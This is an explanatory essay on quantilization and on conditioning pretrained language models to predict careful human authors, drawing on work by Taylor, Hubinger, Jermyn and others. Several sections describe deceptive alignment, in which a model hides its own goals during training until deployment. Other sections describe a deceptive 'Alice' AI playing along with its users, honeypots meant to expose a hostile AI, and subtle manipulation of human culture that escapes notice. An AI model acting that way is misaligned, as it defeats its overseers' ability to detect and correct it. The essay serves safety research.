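# Prompting pretrained language models to act as a careful human would

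## How a language model predicts an author, and why quantilization needs a careful human

One way to make an AI system safer is to let it act only as a careful person might. Anyone who wants to build such a system probably has a language model available, but a language model starts out as a text predictor, with no task and no instruction to be careful. Whether a prompt can get a careful person's actions out of it depends on two questions: how a predictor responds to prompts, and how good the imitation has to be. Quantilization, a method that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a research nonprofit) proposed in 2015, makes the second question precise. A quantilizer picks at random among the better actions that a trusted source, usually a human, might take, instead of searching for the best possible action.

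### Base models and assistants

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts well how documents in a very large collection (books, news articles, code, forum threads) continue. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the sequence produces a continuation of any length. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, or pretrained predictor.

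Given a question, a base model produces whatever would plausibly come next in a document containing it, which might be an answer, a second question or an advertisement. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. Continuing a story like that takes some model of what each character wants and knows, and of the writer telling it.

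Most people only use post-trained assistants. Developers make these by training a base model further, first on example dialogues and then with preferences or rewards, until it answers in a set character. Researchers disagree about how much this changes the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mostly teaches format and style. This view is supported by the fact that a few well-chosen examples or a suitable prompt can draw much of an assistant's behavior out of a base model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives further support. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of two assistants that marks the assistant character. When the corresponding base models were pushed along that direction and given openings such as "My job is to", they tended to continue in the voice of helpful human types. Base models therefore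 seem to represent helpful people before any assistant training.

Post-training does, however, change how a model predicts people. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) wrote 400 prompts in which a user says a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. Each prompt stops just before the result, so the model has to predict the user's next word, and nothing in the prompt makes either side of the coin likelier. Base models gave the two outcomes about equal probability at nearly every size. Most post-trained versions favored the outcome that led to the harmless task, with a probability of about 54% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 83% in Qwen 2.5 14B. The assistant's preferences had affected the model's predictions about someone else. The prompts are artificial, and one small model, Gemma 3 4B, leaned slightly the other way. Still,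 the results are a reason to start from the base model when estimating what people would do.

### A prompt as evidence about who is writing

A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so a prompt serves as evidence about the document the model is continuing. If the prompt is "You are a careful engineer", the continuation depends on which sorts of documents open that way. Conditioning means restricting a predictor to continuations that fit some evidence, and Marks and colleagues use the word in this ordinary probabilistic sense when they describe how a prompt can make a base model act as a rough assistant.

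It helps to sort the possible documents by implied author, the kind of writer or process that could have produced the text so far. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a useful definition of the related term "persona": the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict behavior. An implied author need not be a person. Web text includes a good deal that automated processes wrote. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of each author after the prompt:

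P(author | prompt) ∝ P(author) × P(prompt | author)

The first factor on the right is how common that kind of author is in the training text, and the second is how readily such an author would have written the prompt. The sign ∝ means that one multiplies the two for every author and then rescales the results to sum to one. The prediction itself is a mixture, in which each author contributes continuations in proportion to that author's weight:

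P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(continuation | author, prompt)

with the sum running over all authors. *PICLe* (2024), a method for drawing a chosen persona out of a model, starts from the same decomposition.

This medical example assumes that only three kinds of author exist: textbook writers, forum posters, and novelists. One prompt is "My dad takes blood pressure pills, is ibuprofen ok for his back?" Another is "Case 4. A 58-year-old man taking lisinopril asks whether he may use ibuprofen for back pain." All the numbers below are invented. "Fit" is how many of every million documents by that kind of author would contain the prompt.

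| Implied author | Share before any prompt | Fit to "My dad…" | Share after it | Fit to "Case 4…" | Share after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 10% | 1 | 1% | 30 | 91% |
| Forum post | 50% | 20 | 92% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Novel | 40% | 2 | 7% | 0.5 | 6% |

Suppose a textbook would go on to warn about the kidneys 90% of the time, a forum post 40% and a novel 10%. If we weight these rates by the shares, the casual prompt yields the warning in about 38% of continuations and the clinical one in about 84%. The clinical prompt resembles text by people who are usually accurate, though it doesn't ask for accuracy or care. Novelists still have a 6% share because novels have doctors in them. More evidence in the prompt can shrink that share. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, reports a theoretical result that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make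 a model behave like any one component of the mixture.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests this picture on an artificial encyclopedia to which three types of author contribute equally. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes a different set, and the third type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted a type-A author, 33% a type-B author, and 36% only an author who believed everything. A linear readout of the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average over type-A articles, the network produced type-A statements 89% of the time. A network trained on an incoherent encyclopedia could therefore still write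 like one of its coherent contributors.

Larger models show a rougher version of the effect. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people on the internet mostly get wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith", who had thought carefully, raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained any information about the questions. The models are several generations old, and roughly 42% of the answers were still untruthful with the professor prompt, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

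None of this establishes that a language model keeps a list of authors and applies Bayes' rule to it. The Bayesian reading goes back at least to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which derived it for training text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested real models for a property that any exact Bayesian learner must have. When the order of the data carries no information, the learner's present forecast must equal the average of its possible future forecasts. If it could predict which way its forecast would change, it should make that change now. The paper reported violations of this property in its experiments, found that uncertainty did not shrink as it should with more data, and concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. The mixture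 formula is therefore best treated as a model of behavior, useful for working out which way a prompt will push the output but much less useful for calculating exact probabilities.

### What a quantilizer is, and what it guarantees

Quantilization is meant to address a common failure in which a designer gives a system a score to maximize, the score leaves something out, and the highest-scoring behavior is one that nobody wanted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners and got its points by circling through a single boost, without ever finishing the race. The harder a system searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find this kind of behavior.

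A quantilizer searches less hard than a maximizer, and only among actions that a trusted source might take. It has a base distribution D, which gives a probability to each possible action; a scoring function U; and a fraction q between 0 and 1. In effect, it ranks the actions by U, keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under D. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer takes a random action from the top tenth. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer over the actions that D allows. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, suggests using human actions as the base and describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

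The guarantee takes two lines. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Actions below the cut-off get nothing, and the ones above it have their old probability divided by q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

(an action that sits exactly on the cut-off gets what is left over, which is also within the limit). Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of each action, meaning whatever harm the score fails to count, and assume that it is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

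Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the hidden cost c is.

Suppose one human plan in 10,000 does a million dollars of damage that the score doesn't measure, and the other plans do none. A plan drawn at random from the human distribution does $100 of damage on average. In the worst case for a 0.1-quantilizer, the damaging plan is in the top-scoring tenth, so its probability rises to one in 1,000 and the expected damage to $1,000. If the damaging plan has the highest score, a maximizer always chooses it and does the full million dollars of damage.

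Taylor also showed that no rule with the same protection can have a higher average score. If a rule gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability D(a), a hidden cost on that action alone would break the bound. Any rule that respects the bound for all possible costs must therefore give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under that cap by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities add up to 1.

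The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from D is a common measure of how far such a rule has moved from its base. It is the average of log(Q(a)/D(a)) over actions drawn from Q, in bits or nats depending on the logarithm. Its value depends on the direction in which it is measured. The divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer from its base is at most log(10), about 3.3 bits, but the divergence of the base from the quantilizer is infinite, because the quantilizer never takes most of the actions that the base allows.

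The guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose half of all ordinary human actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100, so that the average is zero. A 0.5-quantilizer could end up with only the harmful half. Carey proves that the guarantee disappears once hidden benefits have no upper limit, and MIRI lists actions with very high or very low value among the cases where quantilizers behave poorly. Quantilizers also behave poorly over a long series of decisions. If a system makes two choices and applies a quantilizer with q = 1/8 to each, a particular harmful pair of actions can become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Treating the pair as one decision would limit the increase to a factor of 8. An agent that takes hundreds of steps would have to apply the method to whole plans or accept a bound too weak to be useful.

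Carey also tried the method on three simple video-game and robot tasks with deliberately faulty scores, using records of people playing. The quantilizers beat the systems that maximized the score on all three. A 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better than plain imitation on one task, a simulated hopping robot, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey names two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The system learns from samples of human behavior rather than the full distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. A language model that stands in for a careful human would have both problems.

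### Where the careful human comes from

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm can be up to ten times the base's. In the example above, one plan in 10,000 was damaging. If one in 100 were damaging and those plans scored highest, a 0.1-quantilizer would pick a damaging plan a tenth of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer would pick one every time. The method therefore needs the careful human policy as its base, meaning the distribution of actions that cautious, competent people would take on the task at hand.

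Quantilization needs a careful human because the base distribution has to account for everything the score leaves out. *when to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same theory, states the condition in terms of a teacher, who may forget to mention some failures when writing down the score but should rarely commit them when demonstrating the task. If the people in the base distribution take a certain shortcut one time in five, the quantilizer takes the same shortcut, and may well do so more often, since shortcuts tend to score well.

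Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. It would need a probability for every action in every situation, including the thousands of things a careful person never considers doing. Anyone who could list those things could account for them in the score and would have much less need of a quantilizer. The alternative is to learn the distribution from what people do, which was also an unsolved problem in 2016, when *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) listed robust imitation of humans on difficult tasks among eight open research topics, separately from "mild optimization", the topic that includes quantilization.

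Language models made a shortcut look possible. The alignment researcher Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, starts from the requirement that one should be able to sample from the base distribution many times without ever hitting a bad output. Since no one can specify that distribution by hand, Jermyn proposes to take a model trained on human text and condition it, so that the base becomes

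P(action | good human attempts task)

The conditioning is a short prompt that addresses a good person who wants to accomplish the task and introduces that person's description of how they plan to do it. The model's continuation is one draw from the base distribution. To quantilize, one draws about 1/q continuations and returns the one that scores best. This differs slightly from the definition above, but the same cap applies, because an action is at most ten times as likely to appear in ten draws as in one.

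Jermyn immediately noticed a weakness in the prompt, which fits people who wrongly think they are good just as well as people who are. Such people have a prior share in the mixture and a high fit, so the prompt does little to separate them from the people one wants. Later proposals try to do better by using richer evidence than a single sentence.

A quantilizer also needs a distribution over actions, whereas a base model supplies one over documents, whose authors must be inferred from the text. The probability bound still carries over. If no text gets more than 1/q times its base probability, then neither does any action the texts describe, nor any author who might have written them, including the novelist and the self-deceived. Trust in a careful human is harder to carry over, because the writer of a document and the person acting in it may be different people, as with David and whoever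 is telling the story about him. A plan that reads as a careful engineer's may really be a novelist's idea of one. What people write about their work is also a skewed record of how they do it. For example, an engineer who acts carefully by looking at a risky job and leaving the machine switched off usually writes nothing about it.

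## The case for conditioning a predictor on careful human work

Jermyn's one-sentence prompt about a good person with a task is part of a larger proposal that a small group of alignment researchers developed in 2022 and 2023. They argued that a good enough text predictor could write what capable, trustworthy people would write in situations that have never occurred, such as a research effort with decades to spare and no competitors. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of the idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models* and call it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of a language model. Their running example is AI alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, but they expect the same reasoning to apply to any equally hard task.

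### Cameras and hidden states

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is still a diamond. The model may represent the theft internally, but its output doesn't reveal it. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information from a model "eliciting latent knowledge". Nobody had solved it when Hubinger and colleagues asked what one could safely do with a predictor anyway.

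The paper treats a language model as a predictor of this kind. Its "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. Someone writes something, it reaches the internet, a developer's program copies it, and filters keep or remove it. To predict such text well, a model needs some account of both the world and the camera. The paper represents this as a network of hidden states, meaning facts about the world that the model never observes directly, some of which affect the text it does observe.

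On this view, the model infers the hidden states most likely to have produced the prompt, then predicts the text those states would produce next. For example, news that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow makes it very likely that the treasure is there today. The inference depends on what the model has already learned. Given a report that Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about Hubinger might infer a move home to family, while one that has learned that Hubinger grew up there might infer an earthquake. The prediction step makes the method powerful. If a prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then begins that researcher's notes from a year later, a good prediction of the notes has to include a prediction of the year's work.

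A reader of Hubinger and colleagues' forum version found this framing extremely strong. A coauthor replied that they don't expect a model to contain a Bayesian network or to perform literal backward inference, and that both are only ways of thinking about how a predictor might work. That position is sensible, since Falck and colleagues found violations of Bayesian consistency in real models. The proposal still depends on the empirical assumption that predictions come out roughly as if the model had made these inferences, even for prompts unlike anything in its training text.

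A further limit applies even to a perfect predictor. A prompt can condition it only on text, not on a fact such as "the engineer who wrote this plan is careful", and a careless engineer or a novelist could have written the same text. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, gives the example that one can condition on newspapers reporting that a laboratory has solved the alignment problem, but not on the laboratory having solved it. A reader pointed out that the newspapers would print the same story if the laboratory had made a mistake or if a deceptive AI had misled it, and Jermyn agreed.

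Hubinger and colleagues saw a small version of this with text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, as most documents with that title would. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. They note that they could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at solving the problem.

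### One author or a whole world

The medical example earlier sorted documents by implied author, but Hubinger and colleagues think that larger models, at least, probably represent the writer's surroundings too. What people write depends on their surroundings, and human behavior isn't well defined without some environment to behave in. An engineer's plan, for example, depends on the machine, the deadline and the colleague who will check it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in the most detail and distant events in less, because extra detail about distant events soon stops improving the prediction of text.

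One of Jermyn's readers doubted that a model would simulate a world. AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding, and a simulation of centuries of history would either take an enormous amount of computation or drift into unlikely outcomes. Jermyn replied that "simulation" was a loose word for predicting observations as if from a simulation. The model would need a good understanding of how people think and some basic physical knowledge, such as that human bodies are fragile, but nothing about individual cells. This answers the objection about computation, but it also means that the predictions are only as good as the model's shortcuts, which are hardest to trust in situations that nobody has written about.

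The disagreement affects what a prompt has to describe. It has to describe the author if the model tracks only the author, but if the model also tracks the surroundings, the prompt can describe circumstances in which people usually work carefully and leave the model to infer the care. For example, a change request for a power station's control software that comes with two named reviewers, a test log and a plan for undoing the change is evidence of careful work, even without the word "careful".

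### Likely worlds and the choice of humans

Part of the attraction of a predictor is that conditioning sorts outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they satisfy a request. Arun Jose makes this point in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) with the example of a request for a lot of paperclips. A powerful maximizer might turn everything in reach into paperclips, whereas a predictor describes someone going to a shop and buying a lot of them.

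A short calculation shows how close this is to quantilization. Let w be any hidden state of the world, and E the observation in the prompt. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | E) = P(w) × P(E | w) / P(E) ≤ P(w) / P(E)

because P(E | w) is at most 1. This is the quantilizer's bound with P(E) in the place of q. If the predictor gave the observation one chance in 100, conditioning on it can make no explanation more than 100 times as likely as before. Treutlein (2022), in *Training goals for large language models*, makes the comparison in words: a prompt spends bits on optimizing the output, and a likelier prompt optimizes less and gives something "more analogous to a quantilizer". The two factors multiply. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws from a predictor after a one-in-100 observation can make a bad author up to 1,000 times as likely as that author was in the unprompted model.

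For long prompts, the bound is useful only if it is applied to the probability of the reported events rather than the probability of the exact text. Any exact sequence of 200 words is astronomically improbable, but most of that improbability comes from the wording, which is about equally improbable under every explanation. The main objection to the proposal starts from prompts that report very surprising events.

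Conditioning favors likely text, so the result depends on whose work is likely. Hubinger and colleagues want it to be human work, because they regard text that only humans wrote, even rather unusual humans, as fairly safe. They don't assume the same of text by AI systems, which may have harmful aims. A predictor that continues a dialogue after the label "AI:" is predicting what some AI would write, and that may be dangerous even if the predictor itself is not very capable. Similarly, they argue, one shouldn't take advice from a person doing their best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write, even though that person has only human abilities.

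They also had a sign that the concern was already real. The slightly older text-davinci-002, asked to continue an article headed "The future of AI", ended it with a line saying an AI writer had written it. When they asked for a byline at the start, the model filled in "Sophia". The example is only suggestive, because the model's post-training might have biased it toward calling itself an AI. Even without this example, the more AI-written text there is on the internet, the larger the prior share of AI authors in the mixture.

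Restricting the model to predicting humans creates a problem when the product is a chatbot. If a user asks, a model that predicts a helpful person will say that it is a person, which is false coming from a chatbot even though it predicts the person correctly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting people who are pretending to be AIs, or having a second model rewrite the answers, but acknowledge that either approach makes the conditions stranger. A quantilizer that only proposes actions could largely avoid the problem.

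### How far human work reaches

Training a model directly to imitate particular people would also limit it to human work. Hubinger and colleagues prefer prediction because imitation training doesn't push a model to do better than the people it copies, while a predictor can in principle describe people who have never existed. The mildest version is to predict one real researcher on a good day. If a model could predict that researcher well rested and in a good mood, day after day, the result would be a long run of the researcher's best working days. Since the gap between a researcher's best and worst days is large, this could be much more productive than the actual person.

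They call the far end the "max human" level. It covers any task that some group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, which they suggest is about five years. They expect conditioning to work up to this level because some human source for the output is always conceivable, and the right evidence could in principle lead the predictor to it. Above that level, asking for something no human society could produce practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI. They therefore don't offer conditioning as a method for AI systems of unlimited ability. They hope that the first models able to transform the field will fall below the limit, and that people can use those models to work out how to align the next ones.

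This approach works only if the model already has the ability in question, because a prompt can't supply it. A predictor also uses some of its capacity on details nobody needs, such as which synonym a writer will choose. It could therefore perform worse than systems trained only to get the task done, though the difference is expected to be small.

A quantilizer requires much less than the limit, because its improvement over ordinary careful people comes from the scoring. If conditioning works anywhere in the range that Hubinger and colleagues describe, it should work at this easy end.

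### Why prediction might be easier to instil

So far we have assumed that the model is a predictor. But training only checks outputs, and a model might predict well for some other reason. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own long-term goal, realizes it is in training, and behaves as its developers want so that the goal survives until the model is deployed. They think this is less likely with a prediction objective than with other objectives, mainly because prediction is a simple goal.

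The argument is that a predictor is less likely to become deceptive because its goal is simple to encode. Any capable model, honest or deceptive, needs a detailed picture of the world. Once it has one, the goal of predicting the next token adds very little, since the training penalty is just the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A goal like satisfying human preferences adds a lot, because the model must also encode where those preferences are in its picture of the world and what counts as satisfying them. With such a complicated goal, the model may understand its situation long before it has learned the goal properly, and some simple goal of its own, combined with pretending, may take less to encode than the real one. Both risks are much smaller when the goal is prediction.

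Pretraining also rewards the model for one prediction at a time. Treutlein illustrates why this matters with a model that has learned to prefer the word "banana". If the model cares only about its next output, it writes "banana" where the word doesn't belong, and training corrects it. If it cares about how often it will write the word in the future, it has a reason to hold back until training is over. Pretraining uses text that already exists, so a model gains nothing by making a worse prediction now to influence a later one. *The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024) restates the case and combines the two points. A model can fully learn a goal as simple as prediction before it understands its own situation, and separate predictions give it no practice in trading present performance for future gain.

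Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the argument. A predictor has to encode how its camera works in circumstances that training never covered, which makes prediction less simple than the formula suggests and narrows its advantage over a deceptive goal. A predictor of human text also needs the machinery for long-term planning, because people plan. Treutlein thinks very little change might turn this machinery into a planner with its own aims, and calls this a big problem. Also, no one can check predictions about people who don't exist against real behavior. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that this is the easiest version of the problem they know of, and they would like tools for inspecting a model's internals to confirm the result. Their argument is about base models, and they leave open whether a model that has been through reinforcement learning is still a predictor.

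### Alice and Patient Research

In a 2022 post, Jermyn considers two ways of getting trustworthy research from an ideal predictor, meaning a predictor that stays accurate whatever it is conditioned on. In both, the prompt gives some observations about the world, followed by the opening of a text.

One scheme is to prompt the model to write as a single superhuman researcher. The prompt introduces Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, who wants to help humans and is about to answer questions in an interview. Jermyn lists three versions of Alice who could do well on a set of test problems: a capable and helpful Alice, a confused and overconfident Alice who got lucky, and a deceptive Alice who is really an AI with other aims, playing along for now.

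More evidence of Alice's ability makes it less likely that she is confused. Jermyn first adds her proofs of 132 theorems, then solutions to 47 open problems that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have all confirmed. A deceptive Alice could have faked these confirmations, so Jermyn would also ask to see some of the proofs and check them in the real world.

For the deceptive Alice, Jermyn proposes honeypots, which are conditions that tempt a hostile AI to show itself. In one, a desperate country at war has promised control of its weapons and factories to any AI that passes a superhuman test and helps destroy its enemy, even though this would greatly harm the country's own people. An AI with no concern for humans should accept. One could then have the model produce other observations from the same world and check whether Alice has taken over. But honeypots would not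 catch Alice if she only misbehaved in ways too subtle for anyone to notice, such as steering human culture toward making paperclips over a million years, with every step looking like a free human choice.

The other scheme, Patient Research, describes a world in which ordinary researchers could succeed without a superhuman individual. In the prompt, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its income on the alignment problem. This continues until the year 4000, when researchers claim a solution and publish a textbook with proofs, which other people spend another century checking. The text part of the prompt then introduces the textbook, and the model writes it. Jermyn would generate several textbooks from slightly different histories and compare them.

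Jermyn came to prefer Patient Research because he suspected that no number of honeypots would ensure an aligned Alice. Patient Research is also much closer to what a quantilizer needs. Using Alice means relying on the character of one very powerful author, who has every reason to present herself well. Patient Research depends instead on time, checking by others and the absence of competitors, which make ordinary people's work more reliable whoever they are.

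The scheme's weakness is its reliance on a 2,000-year history. One reader asked why, if the history only primes the model, the scheme is any safer than simply asking for the textbook. It is safer only if the model works out the consequences of the ban and infers that patient humans probably wrote the textbook. Jermyn says that most of the promising uses become much less plausible if the model doesn't stay accurate under such conditions.

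### The present, the future and the edge of the training text

A language model prompted for a textbook from the year 4000 may not be predicting the future, because it was trained only on text from the past. Given a page dated 2050, it might predict what people will write in 2050, or what somebody today would write while pretending that it is 2050. Hubinger and colleagues call the second predicting a counterfactual present, and their best guess was that the models of the time mostly did that.

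Their evidence is informal. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they told it to write from a later date. They also gave text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. It often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting reports of snow in New York in July and of midterm election victories in years with no midterms. They took the results as weak evidence that the model treated text about the future as fiction. These models are several generations old, so the tests are more useful for designing new experiments than for describing current systems.

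Neither predicting the real future nor predicting a counterfactual present is clearly better. Text from the real future may include writing by dangerous AI systems that would be better left unread. Predicting a counterfactual present avoids some of this risk, but it can only supply work that someone might plausibly do now, and asking for more advanced work pushes the model toward strange explanations for the text. Hubinger and colleagues remain neutral, but think that training on dated text could probably teach a model to predict the future if that proved desirable.

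Treutlein is more cautious about prompts set in the distant future. A reader objected that the training data already contains people pretending to write from the future, so the most likely continuation of such a prompt is more pretending. Treutlein agreed that prompting a model trained on human text would probably never produce a real textbook from the future. The post recommends smaller requests, such as criticizing an existing paper or expanding an outline, because these prompts can stay close to text the model has seen. Researchers could then train the model further on the resulting work.

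A reader of Jose's post objected that prompting with "You are a very smart and human-aligned researcher" does not fix that fact in the model's picture of the world. The reader added that a superhuman researcher is a context far from the training text, so the output might stop behaving like a simulated person altogether, and its failures might not look like human failures. The reader also asked whether similar prompts would produce similar or radically different advice. Jose replied that if text and reality diverged badly enough to matter, the problem would probably have shown up in existing models already, and that in Jose's limited experience, models became less sensitive to phrasing as they grew.

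That reply is weaker than the objection, since good behavior on familiar prompts is little evidence of how a model will behave on unfamiliar ones. But the objection is strongest against Alice and the year 4000. The training text contains plenty of work by careful engineers, doctors and accountants doing ordinary present-day tasks, and a quantilizer's base distribution can stay close to that work. The objection applies again when the tasks are new, as they will be whenever an AI system acts in a setting where no human has worked.

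### Reasoning step by step

On most hard tasks, language models write out intermediate steps before answering. Hubinger and colleagues think that this helps in two ways. Careful steps are evidence that the author reasons well, so the model predicts what a better reasoner would write. Breaking a long problem into short steps also gives the model more computation in total, because it does a limited amount for each token.

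A chain of reasoning gives the model extra computation but doesn't determine whose reasoning it predicts. The model predicts each token separately, continuing as whichever author seems most likely at that point. To trust the conclusion, readers have to trust the predicted reasoner at every step, so a chain of reasoning needs the same careful conditioning as a single answer. Evidence of good reasoning isn't enough on its own, because as AI systems become better reasoners than people, excellent steps become evidence of an AI author.

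Conditioning on human work can also reduce performance. People divide problems into parts that suit people, and a model may be good at different parts. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem. One could condition on people whose strengths match the model's, but the better the match, the more the supposed person resembles an AI. One could also have the predicted person plan the work around an AI's strengths, but this implies that AIs exist in that person's world. For a quantilizer, the lower performance might be acceptable, because other people can check plans that are divided up in a human way.

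### What became of the proposal

In an April 2024 post, Hudson reported that the paper had received a mostly positive but muted response and that its authors had mostly moved on to other work. Hudson still thought the arguments were as strong as ever, but conceded that models may need extra training before they can predict hypothetical worlds. A commenter on the post thought the paper was still very relevant and expected a predictor imitating a deceptive AI to be one of the major problems if future systems resemble present ones.

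Another commenter doubted that the method could compete with ordinary training. The commenter argued that models would have to generalize almost exactly as the theory describes. People would also have to wait for larger models to do through conditioning what smaller models could already do with other training, which could easily be riskier. Hudson largely accepted the criticism for current models, but defended the work as preparation for more powerful predictors that companies would build anyway.

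The same commenter argued that the advantage of conditioning is supposed to be knowing which condition one has imposed. If people just keep changing the prompt until the outputs look better, they don't understand most of the optimization and might as well have used reinforcement learning. This applies directly to quantilizers, because a quantilizer's bound doesn't cover selection done before it draws anything, such as trying 50 prompts and keeping the one with the highest-scoring plans.

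## The case that asking for exceptional results changes the predicted author

Supporters like conditioning because a predictor can describe people and circumstances that never existed, but that freedom also causes the proposal's main problem. The more impressive the result described in a prompt, the fewer careful people could have produced it, and the more likely the model is to predict some other kind of author. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem at length and consider it potentially fatal.

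The trouble starts with an unlikely conditional, meaning a condition so improbable under ordinary explanations that the predictor's weight shifts to strange ones. The argument goes like this:

1. A predictor's output is a mixture over possible sources. The weight of each source is its prior share multiplied by its chance of producing the prompt.
2. Careful, competent people rarely produce exceptional results, so a prompt that reports one is very improbable if a careful person wrote it.
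3. Some other sources produce text that looks like an exceptional result far more often.
4. As the reported result becomes more exceptional, weight therefore moves from careful people to those other sources, and past some point most of the output comes from them.
5. The user sees only the text, which may look just as good either way.

Few people dispute the first two premises. Falck and colleagues' results imply that real models follow the mixture formula only roughly, but the argument only needs a rough match. People disagree mostly about the third premise, which depends on how common the other sources are and how likely they are to write such things. They also disagree about whether the results people want lie beyond the point where the weight shifts.

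The problem arises even when a model predicts well, so better prediction doesn't solve it. Someone who gets a letter headed "A cure for every cancer" assumes that a crank wrote it, and is almost always right. A model that continues the letter in a crank's voice has predicted well for the same reason.

### Overclaiming, luck and stored prompts

A prompt might consist of the title page of a paper that claims to solve a famous problem. The author might be an able person who solved it, but might also be someone who got lucky, a novelist, a parodist, or a researcher whose claim is false. The page could also be a prompt that someone once typed into a language model and saved. Or the source might not be human, and might want to mislead its readers.

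False claims are the easiest of these to find. When Hubinger and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", its output offered one only if the title also included the name of the research group ARC. Both outputs were first attempts, with the model set to always pick its most probable next token. With the same setting, an older base model mostly repeated itself, though it also seemed to treat the title without ARC's name as something other than a real solution. Hubinger and colleagues also tried adding a future date to the title, but they dropped that example when further tests suggested that the effect might not be real.

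The ARC prompt stopped the model from avoiding the question, as its writers intended, but it is much less clear that the prompt made a real solution more likely. No group had ever published one, and many papers promise more in their introductions than they deliver. An observation conditional can therefore select for text that promises a solution without making a real solution more likely.

Luck is harder to spot, because a lucky author's report is true. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied systems that learn from records of past games to predict a player's next action from the situation and the final score. To make such a system play well, users prompt it with a high score and have it take the action it predicts. In the paper's simplest example, players choose among three actions. One always scores 1, another scores 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average,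 and the third is also a gamble. If past players chose all three equally often, two thirds of the records with a score of exactly 1 come from the safe action and one third from lucky gambles. A system that copies this mix loses 0.17 per game on average, even when prompted with a score of 1. More data doesn't help, because lucky gambles would still make up a third of those records.

The effect also appeared in larger games with an element of chance. On a scale where the best possible average was 1, conditioning on the score reached 0.80 in Connect Four and 0.57 in the puzzle game 2048. Paster and colleagues then grouped the records by how the player behaved and conditioned on each group's average score, which averaged out the luck and raised the results to 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in 2048.

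Their result suggests that prompts should describe what the author controls. "The engineer whose redesign saved the company $40 million" could describe a careful engineer or one who skipped a safety check and was lucky. A prompt that shows the tests the engineer ran is better evidence of care, because running a test depends little on luck.

The stored prompt is a stranger possibility. The internet contains collections of prompts, and if a report is implausible enough, the likeliest explanation may be that someone wrote it to see how a language model would continue it. A good prediction would then extend the prompt rather than do the work it asks for. Marks and colleagues found something similar when they gave Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, an ordinary one-line request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting. The model closed the quotation mark and wrote out the technical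 settings of a programming notebook, as if the request had been a line stored in a file.

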